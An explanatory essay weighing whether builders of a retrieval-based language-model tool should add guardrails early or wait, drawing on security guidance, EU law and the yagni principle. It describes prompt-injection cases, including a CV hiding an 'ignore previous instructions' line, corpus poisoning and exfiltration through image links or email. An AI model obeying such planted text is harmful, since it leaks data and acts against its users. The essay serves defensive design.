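# Whether to build security controls for threats a language-model tool does not yet face

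## How a tool's use decides which threats can reach it

A language-model tool is software that passes text to a large language model and uses the answer. The attacks it faces depend a good deal on its *scope*, meaning who can currently reach it, whose text it reads, and what it can do. An assistant that answers staff questions from a firm's own manuals has few possible attackers, while one that reads and replies to email from strangers has many, even if both run on the same model.

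A tool's scope can change after it is built. A firm may open an internal tool to its customers or connect it to a new source of documents, and so expose it to a threat that could not reach it before. Builders who foresee such a change must decide whether to add *guardrails* (controls that limit what goes into a model, what comes out, or what the output can cause) before the threat can reach the tool. Either way, they should record their reasoning in a *threat model*, a written account of what a system protects, from whom, on what assumptions, and with which controls.

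### How a document question-answering tool works

Most document question-answering tools use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a body of documents, the *corpus*, for passages that bear on the question, and gives those passages to the model along with the question. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) breaks the process into four steps:

1. The software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning.
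2. It compares that embedding with the stored embeddings of the documents and picks out the most similar passages.
3. It joins those passages into one block of text.
4. The model writes an answer based on the question and the passages together.

Security trouble starts when the tool joins the developer's instructions ("answer only from the passages below"), the user's question and the retrieved passages into a single prompt. It handles every retrieved passage the same way, whoever wrote it. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that this happens automatically, and that the model may treat the passages as trusted context. So anyone who can get a document into the corpus has some chance of influencing the answers.

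### Why a model keeps no firm boundary between instructions and data

*Prompt injection* is text that a model receives as material but follows as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the text to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the tool reads it while working for someone else.

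In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as a command, although the CV was supposed to be data.

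Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind the form runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never interprets data as an instruction. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the most likely next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that operation marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or add markers to show where the data begins and ends. He thinks these methods impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and that they may never stop injection completely.

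David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's identity. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no repair removes the weakness.

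Engineers can make prompt injection less likely or less harmful, but they cannot eliminate the risk. David C advises them to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. He wants both security teams and the people who own the risk to know that prompt injection will be part of the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after the chosen controls and that someone has accepted. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model. His view has held up so far. Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

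A prompt injection can do harm only if an attacker controls some of the text that reaches the model and the model's output can cause damage. Microsoft does not count an injection as a vulnerability unless it has some security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user never intended. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

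*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks and defences, describing each system by its life-cycle stage, type of use and seven design choices, including where its data comes from, how prompts reach it and which resources it can use. It then lists the types of use each threat affects. Poisoning of a RAG corpus can affect chatbots, applications with a built-in model, and agents. Remote code execution, where an attacker gets the system to run a program, affects applications and agents but not plain chatbots.

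### A firm with 3,000 manuals

Suppose a firm has a tool that answers staff questions from 3,000 manuals, all written by its own employees. Only machines on the internal network can reach the tool, and it can only search the manuals and display an answer. The corpus is trusted, meaning that the firm trusts everyone who can write to it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a similar arrangement as common in RAG, with a fixed corpus, sources known in advance, and limited write access.

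Outsiders cannot get text into this model's input. An employee can type anything, including an order to ignore the developer's rules, but would only get an odd answer on their own screen. That answer would be drawn from manuals the employee can already open, assuming that all staff may read all of them.

The firm might index its suppliers' documents so that staff can ask about bought-in parts. It might instead open the tool to the public, or let it send email so that an answer can go straight to a colleague.

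| Change | Path it opens | Who the attacker then is | A control that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents join the corpus | Instructions hidden in a document reach the prompt through search | A supplier, or anyone who can alter a supplier's files | Admit approved sources only, and keep their text labelled and apart from the manuals |
| The tool opens to the public | Strangers type instructions straight to the model | Anyone with an internet connection | Give the public version only those manuals that the public may read, and limit the rate of requests |
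| The tool can send email | An injected instruction can send text to colleagues or out of the firm | Whoever can already get text into the prompt | Restrict recipients to a fixed list, and have a person approve each message |

There is some evidence that a supplier would have a motive to do this. In a post about "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, Microsoft reported more than 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. They show that ordinary companies will try to tilt an assistant's answers, but they are weak evidence that a supplier would doctor a manual, because they travelled through links and targeted the assistant's memory. The attack need not take much effort. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), earlier experiments showed that a single poisoned document can be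 enough to produce a chosen wrong answer. The firm's tool might then recommend the wrong part and cite a genuine supplier document in support.

Opening the tool to the public lets in people the firm knows nothing about. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes how they might try to override the tool's rules or extract the contents of restricted files. Extraction is probably the greater worry, since the manuals were written for colleagues. Strangers can also flood the tool with requests, which is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list rate limits among the defences against this kind of attacker.

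Permission to send email increases the damage an attack can do, though it adds no new attacker. David C describes the worst case as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools the model can call. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant tricked into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which leaves a tool open to data theft.

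The changes also compound, so assessing each one separately will miss some threats. If the firm only adds email, the attacker still has to be an employee. But if it has also indexed supplier documents, a supplier could plant a line in one that makes the tool email out passages from the firm's own manuals.

### No path, an unlikely path and an unexamined path

When builders say that a threat "does not apply" to their tool, they may mean any of three things.

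They may mean that the threat has no path to the tool. No supplier can get text into the firm's prompt today, because the index holds no supplier documents, but a change that the firm can name in advance would create a path. This is a *conditional threat*, and the dispute over building controls early concerns only conditional threats.

They may mean that a path exists but an attack along it is unlikely. For example, an employee with a grudge could edit a manual and hide an instruction in it that distorts the answers colleagues get. The firm may trust its staff and think this improbable, perhaps rightly, but the risk already exists within the tool's current scope. The firm can reduce it, for instance by logging edits, or accept it as residual risk.

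Descriptions such as "written in-house" and "it can do nothing but search" may mean only that nobody has checked. A manual written in-house may include pages pasted from a supplier's data sheet. *DenialRAG* counts company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private sources that can hold text from outside the deployer's control. A tool that only searches may also be able to send data out. Microsoft describes an attack in which injected text makes the model include an image link in its answer, with the user's data in the link's address. When the user's browser fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server without a click. A search tool that displays its answers in a browser may therefore have a way to send data out that its builders overlooked.

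When a threat model lists no path for an attack, it is hard to tell whether no path exists or nobody has looked for one. A firm can claim there is no path only after someone has traced where all the text in the prompt comes from and what the output can trigger. Until then, the firm doesn't know whether it is safe now, and the right response is to find out.

### Detectors and deterministic controls

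Guardrails differ in what they can guarantee. A *detector*, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, judges whether text looks like an attack. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. Detectors miss some attacks, and Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* warns that they sometimes block legitimate actions. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes that seller's chief executive as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

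A *deterministic control* is a limit, enforced by ordinary code or permissions, that holds whatever the model outputs. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image-link attack to Microsoft, the company stopped data from leaving by that route rather than relying on recognising the malicious text. In the example firm, a fixed list of permitted recipients in the mail code would hold even if an attacker fully controlled the model's output.

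The guarantee covers only what the code limits. A list of allowed recipients does not prevent the tool from showing an employee a false answer. Code can enforce only part of human approval. It can ensure that no email leaves until someone clicks "send", but it cannot make that person read the message first.

### The question

If a threat cannot reach a tool within its current scope, but the builders can name a change that would let it, should they add a control against that threat now, before the change?

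Building a control before it is needed adds upkeep and complexity, slows work and, if the control is a detector, wrongly blocks some requests. Leaving it out may mean having to retrofit it later to a system that was built without it.

One position is to build controls early, so that they are already in place when the tool's scope changes. Another is to add each control only when the change that makes it necessary is about to happen. A third is to build now only what would be hard to add later, and to record every other conditional threat with a *trigger condition*, an observable change after which someone must reassess the accepted risk.

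## The case for building controls before they are needed

This section uses "early builders" for people who want a tool's design to cover the uses it will probably grow into as well as its scope at launch. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies argued for something similar across all software, setting out principles for building security into products from the start. Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design* quotes the preamble, which tells makers to "take ownership of improving security outcomes for customers". David C makes the case for language models. SQL injection caused a wave of breaches, and he writes that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if developers do not design applications with prompt injection in mind.

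The agencies wrote about software in general, and David C wrote about a threat that many applications already face. Applying either text to a threat that cannot yet reach the tool therefore requires further argument. People who favor building controls early can offer four arguments and a precedent from the history of SQL injection.

### Designs harden around their first assumptions

If a team assumes that every document is trustworthy, it writes code that depends on that assumption, and more code comes to depend on it as the tool grows. To add a control that treats documents as untrusted, the team must then change all of that code, whereas at the start it would have had to change very little. So if the assumption will probably become false one day, the team should build the control while the design is still easy to change.

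Suppose the example firm starts indexing supplier documents two years after launch. Labelling the old manuals would be easy, since they all came from staff. Finding every place where a supplier's text could end up would be harder, because the features added since launch, such as summaries, comparisons and saved conversations, may each combine passages differently.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* describes a common design in which a single model can call any available function in any context. Such a design would be awkward to convert. The firm recommends changing the set of functions according to the data the model is reading. NCC Group sells security testing and gives no figures for the cost of converting a finished system, so its article is better evidence that such designs are common than that they are expensive to fix.

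### What happened with SQL injection

David C cites SQL injection as a precedent. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults and approaches came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. He fears that developers will repeat the pattern as they embed generative AI in most applications.

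The analogy is weakest on the remedy. Developers who adopted parameterised queries early gained lasting protection, but David C himself doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent. A detector bought today might do little against the attacks of three years from now. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

But the lack of a remedy for prompt injection also hurts the firm that waits. A website owner who had ignored SQL injection could still go back and rewrite the unsafe queries. A firm that has given a model broad permissions and then exposed it to text from strangers has no such repair, and may have to remove functions that its users rely on. The history therefore supports limiting what a tool can do early on much more strongly than it supports building detectors early.

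This history is also about websites that neglected a threat they already faced. The breached sites were taking input from strangers, whereas the firm's tool takes none. David C tells the story in a few sentences and doesn't count breaches, so the account cannot show how many earlier action would have prevented.

### Tools pass to people who never saw the assumptions

One argument for building controls early is that people copy software, connect it to other software and extend it. They usually have the code but not the reasoning behind it, so they cannot tell that the original team left out a control for a reason that no longer holds. If the control is in the code from the start, they get it when they copy the code.

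Suppose the firm's service department copies the manuals tool and uses it on customer complaints. The original threat model depended on staff having written every document, but strangers write the complaints, and the service department never read the threat model. Something similar happened with Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines. Its developers designed it for trusted networks, but some users exposed it to the internet.

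A tool can also become riskier without anyone changing it. NCC Group points out that when one model reads untrusted text and a second model reads the first one's output, the second should be trusted no more than the first. If a colleague feeds the manuals tool's answers into an agent that orders parts, a later decision to index supplier documents would expose the ordering agent to untrusted text too, and the people who run that agent might never hear about the decision.

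This argument depends on written records getting lost. A firm that kept its threat model beside the code, and made developers read it before reusing anything, would need early controls less.

### The people harmed did not choose the risk

A builder saves money by leaving out a control, but if an attack comes before the control is built, much of the loss may fall on people who had no say in the decision. A builder that weighs only its own savings and losses will therefore tend to wait too long, and should build the control earlier than self-interest alone would justify.

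CISA quotes the US National Cybersecurity Strategy as saying that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". European lawmakers reasoned similarly. The preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) says that insecure products add costs for users and society, and that users often lack the information to choose safer ones. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* discusses the Act in the context of the failure of the market for secure connected devices, and says that consumers' health, safety and fundamental rights are among the things at stake.

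The tool's scope determines how far this applies to the example firm. Today a bad answer mostly harms the firm. If the tool could send email, it could send phishing links to people outside the firm. If the firm released a public version, a customer could follow a bad answer and fit the wrong part to a machine.

Harm to third parties, though, is a reason to build a control early only if firms cannot be relied on to notice in time that they need it. A firm that always adds the control a week before it opens the tool harms nobody by waiting.

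### A safe default works when nobody remembers it

People forget to switch controls on, which leaves the tool exposed. A control that is on from the start protects the tool until someone removes it. Builders should therefore put the safe setting in place during design, when they are already thinking about it.

NCC Group gives the example of a model that can call functions, including one that deletes user accounts. Some developers add a check that runs after the model tries to call a function, but they have to write one for each dangerous function. If they forget one, the call goes through, which NCC Group calls failing open. It prefers that the surrounding code pass along the user's session token, the same proof of identity that the ordinary application requires. The function then refuses to run unless that user has the right to use it, so the design fails closed.

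The SQL injection story fits this argument better than the others, because David C credits better defaults with part of the improvement. But the argument works best for permissions. It is weaker for detectors, because a detector that is on by default can block legitimate questions from the first day, and staff who find it a nuisance will want it switched off.

### What the secure-by-design guidance asks

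CISA prepared the second edition of the secure-by-design guidance, dated October 2023, with seventeen US and international agencies, according to ZwillGen's *Secure by Design* (2023). A summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, *Guidance Secure by Design Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk Overview* (2024), gives the two main definitions. A product is "secure by design" if its makers built it to protect reasonably against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. It is "secure by default" if it can withstand common methods of attack.

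Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)*, a practitioner's newsletter, reports that the guidance also calls for makers to list the threats to their products in risk assessments, include protections that account for those threats, and tailor threat models to each product during both development and deployment.

The spirit of this guidance supports building controls early, but its wording supports it less. A duty to protect "reasonably" and to withstand attacks that are already prevalent does not require a maker to counter every attack that a later version might face. The agencies also wrote the guidance for companies that ship software to customers, which the example firm does not do. The guidance is only advice, and its standing in the US is uncertain because CISA now keeps its announcement of the first edition, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default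 Principles and Approaches*, in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and to use the results from planning through to maintenance. The assessment must cover at least the product's intended purpose and *reasonably foreseeable use*, the conditions of use, and how long people will probably use it. Manufacturers must normally support a product for at least five years, so they have to think well beyond launch.

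Breaches of Article 13 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act, including the duty to assess risks, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the other duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

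Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess risks early, but doesn't always require them to build controls early. If one of the Act's security requirements does not apply to a product, the manufacturer may leave it out and record a clear justification. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document with no legal authority, gives the example of a product that could technically process personal data. If neither its intended purpose nor its reasonably foreseeable use involves such data, it may need no specific protection for them.

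### When a planned change becomes reasonably foreseeable

The European Union defines reasonably foreseeable use as use that the manufacturer may not have intended but that is "likely to result" from foreseeable human behaviour or technical interactions. It defines reasonably foreseeable *misuse* as use that goes against the intended purpose but "may result" from such behaviour. The manufacturer must include foreseeable use in the risk assessment and must at least warn users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks.

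Suppose the firm sells its tool to other manufacturers, who install it and load their own manuals. If the firm's brochure says that customers can add their suppliers' documents, that use is part of the tool's intended purpose. Even if the brochure doesn't mention it, customers will probably add those documents when the tool lets them import any file, so the use is reasonably foreseeable. In either case, the firm can no longer treat hidden instructions in supplier documents as out of scope.

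If the instructions say to load only documents written by the customer's own staff, loading a supplier's file looks more like misuse. The European Commission FAQ takes much the same view of installing a product meant for a secure network on an insecure one. Yet a manufacturer cannot escape the duty with instructions that nobody will follow. The FAQ says that conditions of use must be reasonable, and that manufacturers should consider how an average user would use the product as well as the use they intend. For instance, it notes that non-professionals may end up using a tool meant for professionals.

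A change that only the manufacturer can make is different, because the Act covers it when it is made. If the version on sale cannot send email, no customer can make it do so, even if the firm plans to add email next year. Under the Act's preamble, a new feature can count as a "substantial modification" if it alters the product's original functions and increases the risk. The preamble's example is a new input element that needs checks on what people enter. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance treats a later version of a software product as newly placed on the market only if it is a substantial modification. Variants with different functions enabled count as distinct products.

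So the Act supports building controls early for changes that customers can make themselves, and gives manufacturers more room to wait on changes that need a new release. The line between the two will probably stay unclear for some time, because the Act gives no figure for "likely" and the duty does not yet apply to anyone. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), Jones Day expects authorities to consult the guidance even though it is not binding.

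### Which tools fall outside the Act

The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. It doesn't cover products a manufacturer makes for its own use, according to the European Commission's FAQ. This is roughly what the rules mean for the firm's tool.

| How the firm uses the tool | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff search the manuals | No | The firm made the tool for its own use |
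| Staff use it with supplier documents or email added | No | The threats have changed, but the firm still supplies the tool to nobody |
| The public uses it through a standalone website | Probably not | A standalone online service is not itself a product with digital elements |
| Customers buy it and install it | Yes | The firm supplies software commercially |
| An app that the firm sells relies on it to answer questions | Yes, as part of the app | The app could not perform one of its functions without it |

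Whether the Act applies depends on whether the firm supplies the tool to others, not on how exposed the tool is to threats. The firm could increase that exposure by indexing suppliers' files, adding email and opening a public website without coming under Article 13. Advocates of building controls early can cite the Act's method as good practice for such a tool, but they cannot say that the law requires it.

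### What the example firm would build now

People who favor building controls early would look at the three changes the firm can foresee and build the parts of its manuals tool that those changes would strain. They would not have the firm defend the tool as if it were already public.

To prepare for supplier documents, the software would record where each passage came from. The tool's permissions would then depend on the least trusted source in the prompt, as NCC Group recommends. David C cites a similar rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The rule has no effect while staff write all the documents. When someone indexes a supplier's manual, the tool loses any permission the supplier lacks, provided the software treats unlabelled text as untrusted.

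For a public version, each search would run with the user's own login, so a stranger would see nothing until the firm decided what to release. The tool cannot send email yet, so the firm cannot restrict recipients, but it could write one gate in ordinary code that every future action must pass through, with an empty list of permitted actions. NCC Group compares the model to an overconfident intern and this kind of gate to a comptroller who handles all payments.

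The firm would also log what goes into the model and what comes out. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can give early warning. The log would already be useful today because it could help the firm trace a manual that a disgruntled employee had altered. A detector would come last, if at all, because NCC Group regards content filters as a supplement to secure design.

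Supporters of building early consider these measures proportionate because the developers are writing the surrounding code anyway and the firm itself has named the changes it is preparing for. The gate and the permission rule also limit the damage from any injected instruction, whoever planted it, so they would still help if two of the changes happened at the same time. None of the measures relies on guessing whether text is an attack, so none would block a harmless question because of its wording. The firm would still have to maintain the login checks, the source records and the gate. If it never made any of the three changes, the log might be the only part it used.

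## The case for waiting until the threat can arise

People who favour waiting expect that firms will never make many of the changes they prepare for, so controls built early will often go unused. They also think a firm should build each control alongside the change that calls for it, provided it finishes the control before the change goes live.

### The programmers' rule

Programmers call the general idea "yagni", short for "you aren't gonna need it". The rule comes from Extreme Programming, a method of building software in small steps with constant revision. Fowler (2015) explains in *Yagni* that a team should not build something now merely because it presumes the software will need it later. The phrase comes from a conversation in which the programmer Chet Hendrickson kept naming capabilities he said their system would soon need, and his colleague Kent Beck answered each time, "you aren't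 gonna need it".

Fowler imagines a start-up that sells shipping insurance. Its developers are adding storm risks to the pricing software, and they know that in six months they will also need piracy risks, which would take two months to add. Fowler would have them wait four months before starting, even though doing the work now, while they have the code open, looks efficient. He lists four drawbacks of starting now, and each has a counterpart in building a guardrail early.

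| Cost | In Fowler's example | For a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Build | If a navy wipes out the pirates, the team has wasted two months | The firm writes a filter for supplier documents and never indexes any |
| Delay | Storm insurance goes on sale two months later | Staff wait longer for a feature they asked for, or a present risk stays open longer |
| Carry | The unused code adds a couple of weeks to the work on the sales software | Developers must keep the control working through every other change, and a detector may block harmless questions |
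| Repair | The team learns that it wrote the feature the wrong way and has to rework it | A control designed for imagined supplier files does not fit the real ones |

The firm wastes the cost of building only if it guessed wrong about the need, but it bears the costs of delay and carry even if it guessed right. Fowler's cost of carry is the extra complexity that slows other work. The *carrying cost* of a guardrail also includes upkeep and wrongly blocked requests until the threat arises. If the firm never needs the control, these burdens continue until someone removes it, and few developers will volunteer to delete something labelled as a security measure.

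### How often the forecast is wrong

Fowler estimates at least a two-in-three chance that a team is building an unnecessary feature. He takes the figure from Kohavi and colleagues, who analysed features that Microsoft had built and deployed. Only about a third of the features improved the measures they were meant to improve, despite careful analysis beforehand.

If the firm had the same one-in-three chance of needing a guardrail, building it early would save money on average only if adding it later cost more than three times as much. The costs of delay and carry would raise that threshold.

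The finding doesn't apply well to the firm's question, though, which is whether it will ever index supplier documents. Kohavi and colleagues looked at whether features did what their designers hoped once people were using them, and a feature can fail that test even if customers had asked for it. Odds of one in three are far too low if the indexing project already has a budget and a start date, and may be too high if somebody once mentioned it in a meeting.

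The result is more useful as a warning about design. Microsoft's teams could learn from real users and still misjudged most of their features. A firm choosing a control against an attack it has never seen has less evidence to work from.

Other support for yagni is mostly testimony. Willison's *7 posts tagged “yagni”* quotes a 2021 tweet in which the programmer John Carmack wrote that inexperienced developers struggle to appreciate how rarely designing for future requirements is worthwhile. Carmack has long experience, but his tweet includes no data on how often such designs help.

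### Why waiting can pay even when the forecast is right

According to Beck's newsletter post *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* (mid-2026), a firm that is certain to need a control might still do better to wait. Beck wrote only the opening. He presents the rest as text generated by a language model, intended mainly to teach the rule to other models, so the arguments depend more on their merits than on his reputation. He had argued their central idea before, however. The notes to *Kent L Beck* (2025), an episode of the podcast Maintainable, describe him explaining how teams use up their options faster than they realise.

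An option is the freedom to do something later without having to do it. Until the firm builds a control against hidden instructions in supplier documents, it can still choose any control. Building one now gives up that option. According to the post, this is a loss even if the firm turns out to need a control, because waiting would have let it choose once it knew more.

The firm may be sure that it will one day want to stop suppliers' text from steering the tool's answers, but it does not yet know whether suppliers will send files or offer access to a live database, which model the tool will run on, or which defences attackers will have beaten by then. It will learn all of this simply by waiting.

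The other argument is that money spent later costs the firm less in today's terms, because it can use the money in the meantime. Suppose a control costs €20,000 and the firm can earn 8% a year on its money. Paying in three years is then equivalent to paying about €15,900 now, which saves roughly €4,100. That saving is worthwhile, but it disappears if the control costs about 26% more to build later. The post also counts revenue that arrives late because the team was busy with something else. A guardrail earns no revenue, so this applies only if work on it delays a feature that does.

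For a small control, then, the option matters more than the interest. Economists have formal models of when such an option is worth holding.

The post argues that both arguments still hold even if a coding model can write a permission system in minutes, because neither depends on the effort of writing code. Coding models make it easier to build controls too early, and the result looks like diligence. Developers also understand the generated code less well because they did not write it. This nuisance in an ordinary feature is a serious fault in a guardrail, since someone may have to judge years later whether the guardrail is still good enough.

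The case for waiting is also stronger when code is easy to produce. If a model can easily write the control now, it can probably do so in three years, so the firm saves less by starting early. It still saves something, because a retrofit involves more than writing code.

### Problems peculiar to security controls

Fowler and Beck write about software features in general, but security controls have further drawbacks when a firm builds them before any attacker can reach the tool.

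Developers can learn whether a feature works by watching people use it, but they cannot watch a control stop an attack that has no path to the tool. They can invent attacks, but then they are testing the control against their own guesses about what real attacks will look like. Suppose the firm puts a prompt-injection detector in front of its 3,000 manuals. Manuals are mostly instructions, and a line such as "disregard the previous step if the valve is already closed" may well look like an attack. Nobody is planting attacks in the manuals, except perhaps an occasional disgruntled employee, so nearly every alarm will be false. Staff will learn to ignore the alarms, or the developers will make the detector less sensitive until the alarms stop, tuning it on text that contains almost no attacks.

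This objection is weak for deterministic controls because a developer can check in a minute that, for example, an empty list of permitted recipients blocks every message.

Each control also adds code that the firm must defend. If the firm runs its model on its own machines, the questions and passages stay inside its network, but using a detector hosted by an outside vendor would mean sending them all to that vendor. Even the log that early builders recommend would hold copies of passages from the manuals. If the firm later restricted some manuals to certain staff, it would have to restrict those copies as well.

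More seriously, building a control early could leave the firm less safe than waiting, because people may credit the control with protection it doesn't give. Suppose the firm installs its detector in the first year and marks prompt injection as "handled" in the threat model. Two years later, someone proposes indexing supplier documents. The reviewer sees the entry and approves the change, although nobody has ever tried the detector on a supplier's file. If the firm had built nothing, the reviewer would have found a gap and asked what was going to protect the tool, and the developers would have chosen a control after looking at the real documents.

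This depends on somebody reading the threat model before making the change. Otherwise nobody will ask about the gap, and a poor detector is probably better than none. The firm could also reduce the risk of false assurance by describing the control honestly, for instance as "never tested on text from outside". False assurance is more likely with a detector than with a list of recipients, because anyone can read the list and see what it permits.

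Building early also takes time away from threats the tool already faces. A developer who spends two weeks on a gate for emails the tool cannot send has two fewer weeks to find out whether the browser can leak data. Fowler's cost of delay is lost revenue, whereas here the harm is that real risks stay open for longer. The argument is weaker once the firm has dealt with its present risks, and it has little force against a control that is already useful, such as the log.

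### IPsec, a control required ahead of demand

The standards for IPv6, the newer version of the protocol that carries internet traffic, once required every device to include IPsec. This security control protects traffic between two machines at the network level, underneath the applications they run. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006) was an early list of what a device needed to support. The 2011 edition (Jankiewicz, 2011) notes the earlier IPsec requirement and reduces it to a "should", which in internet standards means that a maker needs a good reason to leave something out.

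The change came while the threat remained. Jankiewicz explains it by citing other ways to secure traffic, such as TLS, which protects websites, and SSH, which protects remote logins. None of these suited every need, and IPsec was unlikely to replace the rest. A single-purpose device might need only the protection in its own application, and a sensor with very little computing power could not justify all of IPsec. The old requirement was also lopsided because it made IPsec mandatory but only recommended IKE, the standard way for two machines to agree on keys automatically. Jankiewicz advises against setting keys by hand, which works only in limited cases.

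People who favour waiting can see this as Fowler's cost of repair on a large scale. The prediction that traffic would need protection was correct, but the standards committed every maker to one mechanism, and others spread alongside it. Jankiewicz also warns that a poor fit in one component can make a whole security approach significantly less effective. That is a reason to be wary of choosing components before anyone knows what they must fit.

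The case does not show that the early requirement did any harm. Beckman wrote on a mailing list in October 2015 that many products from before 2011 included IPsec and that the vast majority of IPv6 devices had it by then. If he was right, the requirement may have helped make a useful control widely available, although a device can include IPsec without anyone using it. The threat also was not conditional like the firm's threats, because people could already intercept internet traffic in 2006. The requirement came before there was demand for that particular control, so it is better evidence about choosing a mechanism too soon than about preparing for a threat too soon.

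One related requirement stayed mandatory. Makers that include IPsec must allow for a move to new encryption algorithms, because Jankiewicz expects the preferred algorithms to change more often than the protocols that use them. The next edition, *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019), keeps that rule. Makers must leave room for a replacement but don't have to guess what it will be.

### What yagni permits

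Fowler's rule applies to code written for a presumed future feature. It exempts work that makes software easier to modify, and he thinks the rule depends on such work. A team needs to tidy its code regularly, test it automatically and be able to release new versions at any time. Without those habits, he writes, yagni turns "from a beneficial practice into a curse".

Suppose the manuals tool assembles its prompts in six places and has no automated tests. Its developers cannot cite yagni as a reason to put off thinking about supplier documents, because a control would be hard to add later. They should first move prompt assembly into one place, which would also make today's tool easier to maintain.

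Fowler also allows preparation that adds no real complexity. His example is keeping a program's error messages in a table instead of scattering them through the code, which makes later translation easier. To find such cases, he asks developers to imagine the work that adding the capability later would take. Often they conclude that it would take little more work than adding it now. Sometimes they notice a small step that would make the later work much easier. For the manuals tool, recording each manual's author when the software indexes it might be such a step, since it takes one extra field.

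People who favour waiting can therefore accept the source records that early builders want, if the records stay simple. They would still refuse the permission rules that depend on those records, because the rules do nothing until an outsider's document arrives. People who would build only what is hard to add later are mainly concerned with exactly where to draw that line.

Fowler admits that the rule sometimes fails, leaving a team with a difficult change that would have been easy earlier. He thinks such failures are rare, and that people remember them better than the times the rule saved work. This is an experienced programmer's impression, based mostly on features, and he gives no count.

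### When a late control costs someone else

The insurance start-up loses some of its own sales if it finishes its piracy pricing late, but the firm may lose other people's data if it finishes a control late. Some of the manuals may describe machines built for a particular customer. If the tool opens to the public before the firm has separated those manuals from the rest, strangers can read them. No later fix will undo that, and the customer would bear much of the loss.

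Beck's post addresses part of this objection by arguing that "the expensive retrofit is itself a prediction". A team that builds early to avoid that expense is therefore making a commitment based on a guess, which the option argument is meant to prevent.

That is a fair answer to a vague warning. But a firm that waits is also predicting that the retrofit will be manageable, and the two predictions may not be equally reliable. Developers can count the places in their code that treat every passage as trusted and see whether the number is growing. If it is, the control is becoming harder to add while the firm waits. The post's claim that waiting is better even when the forecast is right depends on the assumption that the retrofit will still be manageable.

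The reply covers what the firm will pay for the work but leaves out the harm to other people, including what a customer loses if the work comes too late.

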